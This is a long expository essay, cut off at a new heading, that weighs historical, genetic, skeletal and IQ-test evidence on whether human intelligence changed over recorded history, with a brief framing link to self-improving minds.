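# Whether human intelligence has grown in recorded history, and what that implies about the self-improvement of minds

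## The claim that human intelligence has not grown, and what would test it

People began to write a little over 5,000 years ago, in Mesopotamia and Egypt, or about 200 generations ago at 25 years per generation. Since then, humanity has gone from tallying grain on clay tablets to sequencing genomes and designing computers. Yet many biologists and people who write about artificial intelligence think that human brains did not get any better over that time. If they are right, a baby born in the Mesopotamian city of Uruk in 3200 BCE would do about as well as her classmates if she were raised in a modern family and sent to a modern school.

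People use this view to reason about what minds could become. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued roughly that if civilisation grew this much while the brain stayed the same, a mind able to redesign itself might grow far faster. Others reply that humanity has been improving its own thinking all along, through writing, schooling and science, without any runaway growth in intelligence.

### Three meanings of "intelligence"

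Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "intelligence" for three things. *Learning machinery* is the brain's inherited design, including the rules by which it learns but not what it has learned. *Trained ability* is what a person can do mentally after upbringing, schooling and practice, without help from other people or external tools. *Collective capability* is what a whole society can discover and do with its stored knowledge, tools, population size and division of labour. The *fixed-brain premise*, the claim that brains have stayed much the same through recorded history, concerns only learning machinery.

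A Babylonian scribe and a modern engineer show how far the three can diverge. Historians know a good deal about how the scribe learned, largely from House F, a tiny house in Nippur that served as a school in the eighteenth century BCE and left some 1,400 tablet fragments. Robson (2007) reconstructs the curriculum in *Mathematics, metrology, and professional numeracy*. Students memorised lists of weights and measures with several hundred entries, then a table of reciprocals and about forty multiplication tables. They counted in base 60, so to divide by 15, a scribe looked up its reciprocal, 4, multiplied by it, and shifted the result one place. Advanced students went on to word problems well beyond what a working accountant needed.

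Some of this was real mathematics. *Square Root Approximations in Old Babylonian Mathematics* (Fowler and Robson, 1998) translates a problem about finding the diagonal of a gate 8 cubits high and 2 cubits wide. The scribe squares the width, divides by the height, halves the result and adds it to the height. That gives 8.25 cubits; the exact answer is about 8.246. In modern notation the method is √(*a*² + *B*) ≈ *a* + *B*/(2*a*), where *a* is the height and *B* is the square of the width. It is accurate when *B* is small compared with *a*².

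An engineer today knows calculus, mechanics and statistics, none of which the scribe knew, so her trained ability is much greater in most areas. But without a calculator she might well lose to a Nippur student at multiplication, because he knew his tables up to fifty by heart and she probably does not.

The best example of collective capability is a small round tablet at Yale, which ISAW's *Before Pythagoras* (2010), an exhibition page, dates to between the nineteenth and seventeenth centuries BCE. On it someone drew a square with its diagonals and wrote the square root of 2 as the equivalent of 1.414213 in decimal, an error of less than one part in two million. Fowler and Robson conclude that the writer was a trainee who most probably copied the number from a reference list. The handwriting is unusually large, and scribes wrote smaller with practice. A list containing the number also survives.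 The precision came from the scribal tradition, just as an engineer who presses the square-root key relies on a device she could not build.

The tablets do not show whether the boy in Nippur was born with a brain that learned more slowly than the engineer's, faster, or at the same rate.

### How the claim arose

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, gave the clearest early statement of the claim that human intelligence has not grown, but he first argued the opposite. In *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864), he argued that once people could make clothes, weapons and traps, natural selection would act on the mind rather than the body. An animal facing an ice age must grow thicker fur or die, but a human can make a warmer coat, so selection would favour people who were better at making coats, and minds should have kept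 improving.

Six years later, Wallace argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that natural selection alone could not explain the size of the human brain. By his figures, apes' brains were about a third the size of human ones, but the brains of people he called savages were at least five-sixths of the European average, and a Stone Age skull from a Swiss lake dwelling matched that of a modern Swiss youth. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for the life such people led, so they seemed to have "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor". Because natural selection cannot build an organ before it is useful, he inferred that some other power had guided human development.

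The essay ranks races, as was common at the time, and its puzzle depends mostly on Wallace's view that a forager's life requires little thought, a view he later abandoned. But he had also noticed that a brain can be capable of learning things that nobody around it can yet teach, and this holds even without the guiding power.

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin and a founder of the statistical study of heredity, thought human intelligence had declined. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he sorted people into equally spaced grades of natural ability and compared how often different societies produced people in the highest grades. Athens, with a small population, had produced fourteen people he counted as illustrious in about a century, including Pericles, Socrates, Plato and Phidias. He concluded that average Athenian ability was "very nearly two grades higher than our own", and likened the gap to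 the one he supposed existed between Victorians and Africans. He also cited the books sold at railway stations as evidence of his contemporaries' lower ability. His biographer Karl Pearson, in the chapter *Early Anthropological Researches*, remarked that the ranking must rest largely on personal impression.

Galton's figures can be converted into *standard deviations*, the usual measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Galton put one person in 4,300 in his grade F, and a sixteenth or seventeenth as many in grade G, which makes a grade about 0.7 of a standard deviation. He was therefore claiming that the average had dropped by well over one standard deviation since the time of Pericles.

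Wallace (1908) reached a different result from almost the same evidence. In *Evolution and Character*, he compared Tolstoy with Buddha and Ruskin with Confucius, found no advance, and reasoned that if the spread of ability has stayed the same, "equality in the highest implies equality in the mean". This inference leaves out population size, which Galton had tried to allow for. The ablest person among a hundred million should be about 1.3 standard deviations further above the average than the ablest among a hundred thousand, because a larger population has more chances to produce an extreme. So if the best minds of a small ancient population really did equal the best of a huge modern one, the ancient average would have been higher.

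A worse problem comes from the same essay, in which Wallace took up an argument by Archdall Reid, a writer on heredity, that a potential Newton born among people with no mathematical notation might leave behind nothing more than an improved trap. If that is right, great works are a poor guide to inborn ability in either direction.

Wallace's other argument, which did not depend on ranking geniuses, was that children do not inherit what their parents learned. The child of a long line of French speakers, for example, has no special gift for French. Knowledge could therefore build up for centuries without changing the brains of newborns, and only some form of selection could change those. He looked through English history since the Saxons for a force that had favoured the clever and found none. The celibate clergy, witch-hunts and the Inquisition made him suspect a slight decline instead. This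 is the better argument, but it shows only that he could think of no cause of an increase, and he had no way to check whether one had been at work.

In *Social Environment and Moral Progress*, Wallace (1913) wrote that if Newton had been born among the pyramid builders, he could probably have done no more than they did. Wallace argued that each early step in science took a genius, and that later generations move faster because they inherit the results, can print them, and have far more people working on them. For evidence, he relied heavily on a theory that the Great Pyramid had served as an astronomical observatory, which standard reference works of his day rejected. His distinction between inheriting knowledge and inheriting a better brain does not depend on that theory.

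The modern wording comes from the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who said that there had been no biological change in humans for 40,000 or 50,000 years and that "everything we call culture and civilization we've built with the same body and brain." Discover Wildlife's *Are humans still evolving* traces the remark to his 2000 essay "The Spice of Life". The remark spread widely, and *They Don't Make Homo Sapiens Like They Used To* (McAuliffe, 2009) called the view behind it "practically doctrine" among the public and leading biologists alike. The claim cannot be right as worded. PBS's *Are We Still Evolving?* gives the example of its writer's own blue eyes and light skin, traits that probably arose many thousands of years after people left Africa. Eye colour tells us little about brains, but the example means we cannot infer that brains are unchanged from a general rule of "no biological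 change".

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist whom people sometimes cite for the same point, made a claim about brain size, not intelligence. In *The Dominant Animal*, a public talk in San Francisco in June 2008, Ehrlich (2008) described a great leap in culture about 50,000 years ago, after which, in the organisers' summary, the brain "hasn't changed in size". Even that is open to dispute, since the Australian Museum's *How have we changed since our species first appeared?* lists a decrease in brain size among the worldwide changes in our species. The talk is more relevant to collective capability. Ehrlich said that among the Inuit he had once studied, everyone knew how everything was done, whereas in a large civilisation no one grasps a millionth of what the culture knows, and physicists cannot build a television set.

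In *Human Natures* (2000), Ehrlich explains why culture should change faster than biology, in a passage quoted in Frost's blog post *The rising curve* (2007). Genes pass only from parents to children, once a generation, while ideas can pass between people of any age, related or not, at any time. Ehrlich adds that culture also alters the selection pressures on genes, through diet, farming and shelter. The difference in speed shows that culture can change faster than genes, but not that genes stayed the same in the meantime.

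The supposed date of the standstill also varies between sources. According to *A Second Human Singularity?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, several contributors to the Royal Society publication "The Sapient Mind" say the brain stopped changing biologically 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, up to 30,000 years before Gould's date. Ehrlich, at least, seems to have based his date on the archaeology of tools and culture, which shows what people did but is only indirect evidence about their brains.

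### Measurement before and after 1905

People judged one another's abilities long before there were tests. Robson describes a literary text, copied by students in House F, in which a senior scribe tells a junior colleague that he cannot divide a plot of land or even hold the measuring tape properly. Such judgments have no common scale, so we can't use them to compare the average ability of people in Nippur with that of people in London. Scores on a standard set of tasks begin in 1905, when the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published thirty short exercises for identifying schoolchildren who needed extra help. Every estimate of human intelligence for earlier periods relies on a proxy, something that survives and may have correlated with intelligence: skull volume, buildings, the number of famous philosophers, or DNA.

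The tests that followed gave rise to *IQ*, a score scaled to average 100 in a reference population, with a standard deviation of 15. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 above 130. Galton's Athenians, with their lead of nearly two grades, would have averaged around 120 by Victorian standards. An IQ is a position relative to other people, and publishers reset the average to 100 when they revise a test, so growth over time shows up only when different generations answer the same questions. Researchers who made this comparison found large gains during the twentieth century, now called the *Flynn effect*.

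The related idea of *general intelligence*, or *g*, comes from the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he observed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he proposed *g* as the common factor that explained this. It summarises how people's scores on many kinds of test correlate, and it need not correspond to any single part of the brain. This matters for claims of growth because a population can improve a great deal at some kinds of question without improving at whatever the tests have in common.

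All such tests measure trained ability. Psychologists hope that the scores also reflect an underlying ability to learn. That may be reasonable for children with similar upbringings, but it isn't for groups with very different schooling. If the students of House F took a modern test, they would presumably do badly at the abstract diagrams, just as modern children would do badly on the table of reciprocals. We could learn little from either result about the brains the two groups were born with.

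Genetics offers a way around schooling, at a price. A *polygenic score* is a sum over many genetic variants, places in the genome where people differ:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each *w* is a weight for how strongly that variant is associated with some trait, such as test scores or years of education, in people living today. Geneticists can calculate the same sum for someone who died 5,000 years ago if enough DNA remains in the bones. But the weights come from people who grew up with modern schools, food and medicine, and a variant that helps a child stay in education now may have had a different effect, or none, on a Bronze Age farmer. A rise in the average score over the centuries would therefore be a reason to suspect that learning machinery had changed, but it would not be a measurement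 of that change.

There may be no measured increase in intelligence merely because nobody had anything to measure it with. Showing that intelligence did not increase requires an instrument good enough to have detected an increase. Wallace made both kinds of claim within a year. In his book he wrote, correctly, that there was "no proof of continuously increasing intellectual power". *Man's Moral Progress Denied* (1913), an article in *The Literary Digest*, reports that he told the journalists who came for his ninetieth birthday that there had been "no advance either in intellect or morals" since the earliest Egyptians. He had no measurement to support that claim, and Gould's sentence would require one too.

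The absence of any visible change within living memory doesn't rule out a slow inherited rise or decline in intelligence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inherited changes in learning machinery had raised average IQ by a tenth of a point per generation. Over the roughly five generations since Binet and Simon's test, the gain would be half a point, too small to pick out from the much larger gains in test scores over the same period. Over 200 generations it would be 20 points, enough to raise the share of people scoring above 130 on the original scale from about one in 44 to one in four. A decline at the same rate would have been just as hard to see. This example is not evidence that either happened.

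A decisive test would be to raise newborns from 5,000 years ago alongside newborns from today. Nobody can do that, so the evidence on learning machinery has to come from skeletons and the DNA in them.

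## Genes and brain size since the beginning of farming

People in the Middle East began farming 11,000 or 12,000 years ago, about 400 generations back. That is enough time for evolution to change the average of a trait that already varies between people and that children partly inherit, but not enough to build a new organ.

### How an average can move in 400 generations

Breeders of plants and animals predict such changes with a short equation:

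*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is the average of the parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation. The *heritability*, *h*², is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences they can pass on. *R* is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If the heritability of IQ is one half and *S* is 0.2 IQ points, then *R* is 0.1 points, the same rate that added up to 20 points over 200 generations in the earlier illustration.

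Average intelligence can shift genetically with very little change in the frequency of any single variant, because thousands of variants influence it, each by a tiny amount. Take a simplified trait that depends on 1,000 variants, each of which raises it equally and has a frequency of 50 percent. If every one of them rose to just over 51 percent, the average genetic value would go up by one standard deviation. With 10,000 variants, a rise of about a third of a percentage point would be enough. Within one person, helpful and unhelpful variants mostly cancel out, so people differ far less than they could in principle. The small changes in frequency add up because they all go in the same direction.

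Such a change is easy to miss. For decades, most specialists thought that natural selection had had little effect on humans since long before farming. David Reich, a Harvard geneticist whose laboratory extracts DNA from ancient bones, explained why in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (2026). Europeans and East Asians descend from a common population that lived 40,000 or 50,000 years ago. Since then, a variant with an advantage of 1 percent per generation could have gone from rare to universal in one of the two groups, yet there are almost no variants that everyone in one group has and everyone in the other lacks. This is good evidence against strong, steady selection on single variants over the whole period, but not against a thousand shifts of one percentage point each.

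### The ancient DNA study

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (*Nature*, April 2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues from Reich's laboratory looked for such shifts in DNA from ancient bones. They assembled DNA from 15,836 people who had lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, including new data for 10,016 of them, and added 6,438 modern people. They were looking for *directional selection*, which pushes the frequency of a variant steadily one way.

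Migration is the main difficulty in detecting selection. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas moved into Europe, and their DNA came to make up 40 to 80 percent of the local population's. Reich told the Dwarkesh Podcast that almost every variant changed in frequency then, largely because the newcomers' ancestors had lived apart from the Europeans' for thousands of years. Someone who only plotted frequencies against time would mistake these changes for selection. So the team divided the region into many small populations, such as one in Britain for a few centuries and another in Hungary, and tested whether a variant's frequency changed in the same direction in all of them between the big migrations.

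For a polygenic score, the sum over many variants introduced earlier, the test comes down to one equation:

*y* = *α* + *γt* + *g* + *e*

An ancient person's score is *y*, measured in standard deviations of the score among modern people. The date when the person lived is *t*, in units of ten millennia, and *α* is a constant. The term *g* is the part of the score that can be predicted from the person's genetic relatedness to everyone else in the dataset, and *e* is the remaining error. The team wanted to estimate *γ*, the steady change in score per ten millennia that relatedness can't account for.

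Akbari and colleagues initially found a trend in the score for height so strong that the odds against chance had 159 digits, but it disappeared when they applied the correction. Many other trends remained after the correction. The team found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeded 99 percent, and projected at least 3,800 in all, although directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of the total change in variant frequencies.

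The strongest single signals clustered in genes for immunity, and the team found no such clustering for behavioural or psychiatric traits. That fits the arithmetic above. If selection on a trait is spread over thousands of variants, each one moves too little to stand out, and only the sum can show the trend. The team therefore computed scores from 563 modern studies of traits and diseases. These are some of the scores that moved:

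| What the score predicts today | Change per ten millennia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 ± 0.13 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |

The rise in the intelligence score is spread across many genetic variants. When the team used only the direction of each variant's effect and ignored its size, they got 0.70 instead of 0.74. The signal in the scores for intelligence, income and schooling faded only after they deleted between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome.

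The team also repeated the calculation in a sliding 2,000-year window and found that most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, with a trend close to zero since then. Reich told the Dwarkesh Podcast that selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at a rate of about two standard deviations per 10,000 years. At that rate the score would have risen by 0.4 standard deviations in that time, which is more than half of the total. The schoolboys of House F lived near the start of that period, and the Athenians whom Galton admired lived near its end. So a good part of the change falls within recorded history, contrary to the fixed-brain premise.

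### How far to trust the trend

Reich said that he and his colleagues were incredulous when they saw the signal for schooling, and they looked for ways it could be an accident of migration. One check used measurements from East Asia of which variants go with more years of school among people living today. East Asia's history of migration is unrelated to Europe's, so these measurements should not match the European trend if that trend were an artefact of population mixing. Akbari and colleagues found that the variants that go with longer schooling in East Asia had tended to become more common in ancient West Eurasia. All three of their statistical tests showed this, and the weakest gave odds against chance of about 14,000 to one.

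The other check used families to isolate a variant's direct effect on the child who carries it, by comparing the variants that parents passed on with those they did not. A variant can also be common among educated people because parents who carry it raise children differently, or because it is common in a well-schooled part of the country. Using only direct effects on schooling, the team again found an upward trend in all three tests. Trends that strong would arise by chance 1.6 to 2.9 percent of the time. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because the family analysis covered 34 traits and one of them would be expected to do that well on any given test by luck. The family samples are also still small. Both checks concern schooling, so they support the result for intelligence only through the large genetic overlap between schooling and intelligence.

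Related studies suggest that the rise did not extend to everything that helps a child at school. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* compares the genetic scores of 3,244 ancient West Eurasians with when they lived. The score for general cognition rises steeply towards the present, while a score built from fast-evolving stretches of DNA linked to language stays flat. The sample comes from a public database that overlaps with the Harvard team's, so these results are only partly independent. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* reports no overall selection on dyslexia-linked variants over 15,000 years, but it used only 104 variants and could easily have missed a shift spread over thousands of variants.

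Critics who have published since April mostly accept that something changed but dispute what it means. Eric Turkheimer (2026), in *Richard Hanania on Race and Intelligence*, points out that archaeologists find remains from different periods in different places, so changes over time are hard to separate from differences between places, and studies of this kind are unusually vulnerable to the problem. He describes the relatedness correction as a novel answer to it and doesn't claim that it fails. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), notes that the test for single variants assumes selection of constant strength, so it probably missed cases where selection changed over time. He still welcomes the overall finding. In 2007 he and his colleagues had inferred from the DNA of living people that human evolution had sped up over the past 40,000 years.

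### What a shift of 0.74 could stand for

It is tempting to multiply 0.74 by 15 and announce a gain of 11 IQ points. That is wrong, because the 0.74 is in standard deviations of the *score*, and the score is a poor predictor of IQ. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* describes one such score, built from the test results of 269,867 people in 14 European cohorts, which explains about 5.2 percent of the variation in intelligence. The correlation between score and intelligence is the square root of 0.052, or about 0.23. Among people alive today, then, someone whose score is 0.74 standard deviations above average would be expected to have an IQ higher by

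0.74 × 0.23 × 15 ≈ 2.5 points.

This would be the whole gain if only the variants in the score changed. But a score that captures a twentieth of the variation leaves out most of the variants that matter. If selection acted on intelligence itself, those variants should have changed too, each in proportion to its effect. The expected gain is then 0.74 × 15 × *h*² / 0.23, which is about 24 points with a heritability of one half and about 10 with a heritability of one fifth. This estimate gets larger the worse the score predicts IQ, because more of the change has to be assumed rather than measured.

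Selection may also have acted on something else, such as body fat, and changed the frequency of the scored variants as a side effect. In that case, the variants left out of the score could have stayed at the same frequency or shifted in the opposite direction, and the net effect on intelligence could be zero or negative. The same 0.74 is therefore compatible with anything from a slight decline to a gain of more than 20 points, and narrowing that range requires further assumptions.

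Nobody can determine an ancient person's IQ from their DNA. The study that quotes the 5.2 percent figure estimated IQs for individuals from cultures such as the Jomon of prehistoric Japan, but even for a living European, knowing a score of this quality reduces the uncertainty about their IQ only from 15 points to 14.6. The weights are also suspect for ancient people, and not only because they reflect modern schooling. A variant often gets its weight because people tend to inherit it together with a neighbouring variant that has the actual effect, and Hawks points out that these pairings differ between populations, including past ones.

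The raw averages of ancient groups are the least reliable of all. Reich told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the hunter-gatherers of Europe score three standard deviations below the modern mean, and that the early farmers who replaced most of them score about at the mean. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on Anthropology.net, recounts that when the study first appeared as a preprint in 2024, the writer Emil Kirkegaard concluded that "the hunter-gatherers were apparently much duller than the farmers." Hawks warns that scores may be bad estimators for such comparisons between distant populations. The figure of 0.74 does not depend on this comparison, because the test removes differences that arrived by migration.

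For the same reason, the study does not rank people alive today. It follows change over time within one region and does not compare living populations. Reich's group has since begun studying a second region. *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia* (Barton, Rohland and colleagues, 2026) tested about seven million variants in 1,862 ancient East Eurasians. According to Hawks, it found 40 variants under selection and a pattern of evolution similar to that in the west. Africa will be harder to study because DNA survives poorly in warm climates.

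### What was being selected

Akbari and colleagues say they do not know which trait gave people an advantage. Schooling, household income and test results did not exist in preliterate societies, so selection must have acted on some other effect of the same variants. To narrow it down, they split the genetic influences on schooling into a cognitive part and a non-cognitive part, which covers whatever else keeps people in education. Both parts showed selection, with no significant difference between them. Variants that predict brain volume, which overlap somewhat with those for schooling, showed no trend.

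The variants that lower the risk factors for type 2 diabetes are largely the same as those that raise the scores for schooling, income and intelligence, and the score for body fat changed more than the score for intelligence. The data do not rule out the possibility that farmers with a steadier food supply benefited from storing less fat, and that the intelligence score rose as a side effect.

Reich guesses that all these scores reflect some general disposition to plan ahead or put off rewards, though he called this hand-waving on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The genetic predictor of schooling is also closely tied to the age at which women have their first child. In some conditions people might do best by having many children early, and in others by having fewer children later and investing more in each. Selection could then make the same variants more common in one period and less common in the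 next. This would explain why evolution had not already driven the score as high as it could go, which is puzzling if the score simply measures intelligence, since intelligence should have helped hunters too. But the explanation was made to fit the data, and nobody has tested it yet.

Some people had expected the score to fall, because settled life might have relaxed the pressure on individual brains. Foragers must each know how to find food, make tools and build shelter, while a city dweller can rely on specialists. Reich thought his Harvard colleague Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture shapes human evolution, might have predicted such a fall. The score's rise counts somewhat against that view but doesn't refute it, because the selected trait is unknown.

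### The case for a slow decline

The best-known argument that human intelligence has been declining comes from Gerald Crabtree, a Stanford biologist, in *Our Fragile Intellect* (2013). He estimated that 2,000 to 5,000 genes have to work properly for normal intellectual and emotional function. Every child is born with some new mutations, and a random change to a working gene is more likely to damage it than to improve it. Crabtree calculated that over the past 3,000 years, or about 120 generations, everyone has probably acquired at least two harmful mutations in these genes. He argued that a serious error of judgement could kill a hunter-gatherer but was less likely to be fatal in dense farming societies, so selection no longer removed the damage. He said he would bet that an average Athenian of 1000 BCE would be among the brightest people we know.

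The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell replied in *Genetic Entropy and the Human Intellect* (2013) that Crabtree had counted new mutations but neglected those that selection removes. Selection can remove a mutation even if its carriers have only slightly fewer surviving children. If *U* new harmful mutations arrive per person per generation, and selection removes a fraction *s* of those already present, the number each person carries settles at *U*/*s*. Crabtree's figure of two mutations in 120 generations makes *U* about 0.017. If each mutation reduces its carriers' surviving children by 1 percent, the number levels off at 1.7 per person, and people in 1000 BCE would already have carried about that many. Intelligence would have declined steadily since then only if selection against such mutations had nearly stopped 3,000 years ago, and Crabtree had no measurement to show that it did.

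The ancient DNA does not settle this dispute. The intelligence score was rising for part of the period in which Crabtree thinks intelligence fell, but such scores are built mainly from common variants, and he was worried about rare, recent and damaging ones. In principle, common variants that raise the score could have spread while damaging mutations accumulated. Geneticists could test his hypothesis by checking whether ancient people carried fewer damaging mutations in genes important to the brain. There is little reason to believe it until somebody shows that they did.

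A recent decline in one genetic score is better documented. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge, Thorleifsson and colleagues (2017) computed a polygenic score for schooling in 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. People with high scores had fewer children and had them later, even among people with the same amount of education, so time at university can't be the whole explanation. Kong and colleagues added that the full genetic component of schooling could be falling two or three times as fast, because the score captures only part of it.

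At the Icelandic pace of a tenth of a standard deviation per century, the schooling score would fall by ten standard deviations in 10,000 years, about 16 times its long-term rise. Selection evidently can't have run at that pace for long, or we would see a far larger change in the ancient data. A modest trend over 10,000 years may be the remainder of many faster movements that largely cancelled out. We can therefore infer little about the next thousand years from eight decades in one country, and a flat average over two millennia could include rises and falls.

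### Smaller skulls, larger skulls

Brain size is the older kind of evidence, and the kind Ehrlich had in mind when he spoke of an unchanged brain. DeSilva, Traniello, Claxton and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, analysed 985 fossil and modern skulls with a statistical method that looks for dates at which a trend changes. They found that growth sped up 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. Drawing on studies of ants, which divide labour and make decisions as groups, they suggested that once people could store knowledge outside their heads and decide things collectively, each person could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy.

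Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) examined the same data in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* and found no shrinkage, either 3,000 years ago or at any other time since our species appeared. The dataset reaches back almost ten million years, but more than half of the skulls came from the past century. Only 23 dated from the period when brains supposedly shrank, and they came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. These places became complex societies at different times, so if DeSilva and his colleagues were right, brains should have shrunk at different times too, and 23 skulls can't show that. DeSilva and a larger group replied in 2023 with *Human brains have shrunk: the questions are when and why*. As the title indicates, they still held that brains had shrunk but were no longer certain when. Brains may well have shrunk somewhat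 since the Ice Age, but the link to writing and cities 3,000 years ago looks weak.

Even a real reduction in brain size need not be genetic. DeCarli, Maillard, Pase and colleagues (2024) measured brain scans from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in a Massachusetts town since 1948. The average volume inside the skull was 1,234 millilitres for people born in the 1930s and 1,321 millilitres for people born in the 1970s. An increase of 7 percent in forty years is far too fast for natural selection, and the likely causes are better nutrition and health in childhood. If living conditions can add 87 millilitres, then hunger and disease in early farming villages could have taken a similar amount away, and we can't determine from skulls alone whether genes were involved. The only direct evidence on the genes is the brain-volume score in the ancient DNA, which is flat and supports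 neither an inherited decrease nor an inherited increase in West Eurasia.

It would also matter less than people tend to think. Pietschnig, Penke, Wicherts and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that volume accounts for about 6 percent of the differences in IQ. If a standard deviation of brain volume is about 120 millilitres, the Framingham increase is 0.7 standard deviations and would predict a gain of about 2.6 IQ points, assuming that larger volume causes higher IQ. Men's brains are on average about a tenth larger than women's without a matching gap in average IQ, so a brain's organisation must matter more than its size.

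### What remains of the fixed-brain premise

It is no longer safe to assume that human learning machinery has stayed exactly the same throughout recorded history. In the one region with enough data, genetic variants that today go with higher test results became more common, and did so fastest when people there were already keeping written records. Gould's "same body and brain" was a reasonable summary when the only available test looked for single variants that had swept through whole populations. The shift of 0.4 standard deviations in the score during the Bronze and Iron Ages may have meant nothing for the brain, but anyone who repeats Gould's summary now has to explain why.

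There is good evidence for a weaker version of the premise, that the basic design of the brain, including whatever allows people to invent farming, writing and states, was complete before any of these existed. The best evidence is that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world, including the Americas, whose populations had been separate from those of the Old World for thousands of years. Reich said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nearly everyone in the field accepts that the common ancestors of these peoples, some 70,000 years ago, already had the necessary abilities. His laboratory also searched the genome for a mutation that swept through all of humanity between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, when art and new tools became common, and found none. In West Eurasia itself, the scribes of Uruk were writing more than a thousand years before the score began its steepest rise.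 Selection during the Bronze Age may have shifted the average within the existing range of human ability, but it came too late to have made civilisation possible.

Support for the premise depends on the period. Over the past 2,000 years, which include the scientific and industrial revolutions, the score in West Eurasia shows no clear trend, so it gives no reason to credit those revolutions to better brains. For the 2,000 years before that, the conversions above would turn the 0.4 into a gain of one to 13 IQ points if selection favoured intelligence at all, and possibly into no gain if it did not. Some measurements therefore support the premise that the brain has not changed since the Roman Empire, but extending it back to the first clay tablets is an assumption.

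## What a century of intelligence tests shows

Since 1905, psychologists have been able to estimate mental ability from test scores rather than bones. They have tested millions of people, sometimes putting the same questions to people born decades apart. Average scores rose by nearly 30 IQ points between 1909 and 2013. That is more than even the generous estimate of what selection could have added in West Eurasia over 10,000 years, so either people became far more intelligent within living memory, or scores can rise a long way without a matching rise in intelligence.

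### Comparing old tests with new ones

In the early 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, noticed that test publishers' manuals could be used to compare generations, even though each new edition reset the average to 100. To show that a new edition agreed with the old one, a publisher would give both to the same people and print the two averages. Flynn recalled in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that in every case people scored higher on the older edition. For example, children who averaged 100 on the 1972 edition of the Wechsler test for children averaged 108 on the 1947–48 edition.

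The same children took both editions, so the gap comes from a difference between the two groups of children whose scores set each edition's average. A performance that was average in 1972 would have been 8 points above average 25 years earlier.

The editor of the *Harvard Educational Review* thought this evidence was fragmentary, so Flynn looked for every study in which the same people had taken two or more of the main American tests. He found 73, with 7,500 participants aged 2 to 48. In a 1984 paper, he concluded that white Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 points a year, and that the rate was similar for all ages.

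Arthur Jensen, a Berkeley psychologist and the best-known defender of general intelligence (*g*), had several doubts. The samples might not have been representative, and the questions had changed between editions. Young people might have been reaching their peak earlier than their parents had. Above all, the American tests contained material that children learn at school. Jensen therefore wanted results from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a wordless test in which a person picks the shape that completes a pattern. He expected no gains on it, and Flynn expected hardly any.

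Flynn recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that in November 1984 he received scores from a Dutch researcher showing that Dutch men had made very large gains in a single generation. Military data like these met most of Jensen's objections, because armies in several countries tested nearly every young man, near the age when scores peak, and had used the same questions for decades. Flynn's 1987 paper covered 14 countries, and the gains were largest on tests like Raven's. Young men in the Netherlands, Belgium and Israel had gained 18 to 20 points in a generation. Norwegian gains were similar until 1968, then slowed to 7.5 points per generation.

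### Which abilities rose

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) is the most complete analysis, pooling 271 samples with almost four million people from 31 countries. It separates *fluid* ability (solving unfamiliar problems with little prior knowledge) from *crystallised* ability (using what one has learned).

| Kind of ability | A typical task | Gain per decade, in IQ points |
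|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Complete a pattern or a series of numbers | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Decide whether two drawings show the same cube, rotated | 3.0 |
| Full test battery | A mixture of tasks | 2.8 |
| Crystallised | Define a word, name a capital city | 2.1 |

The rate of increase varied widely. On full test batteries, people gained 0.8 points per decade in the early twentieth century, 7.2 from the 1920s to 1935, and 2.1 from 1935 to 1947. The rate then rose to 3.0 and fell to 2.3 in the mid-1970s. Crystallised scores almost stopped rising after 1987. Pietschnig and Voracek suspect that hunger and stress caused the dip around the Second World War, though they did not test this.

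Gains varied even more between individual Wechsler subtests than between broad categories. In the Similarities subtest, an examiner asks how two things are alike. Flynn put the gain there at perhaps 20 points per generation, slightly more than on Raven's. People in English-speaking countries had gained little or nothing on Arithmetic, Information and Vocabulary, although German speakers had improved substantially at vocabulary. For part of the same period, American school leavers' scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, were falling, partly because a wider range of students was taking it. But nobody has found an improvement in schoolwork anywhere near as large as the rise in IQ scores, which included large gains by American children on puzzles they had not been taught to solve.

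### The average person of 1900

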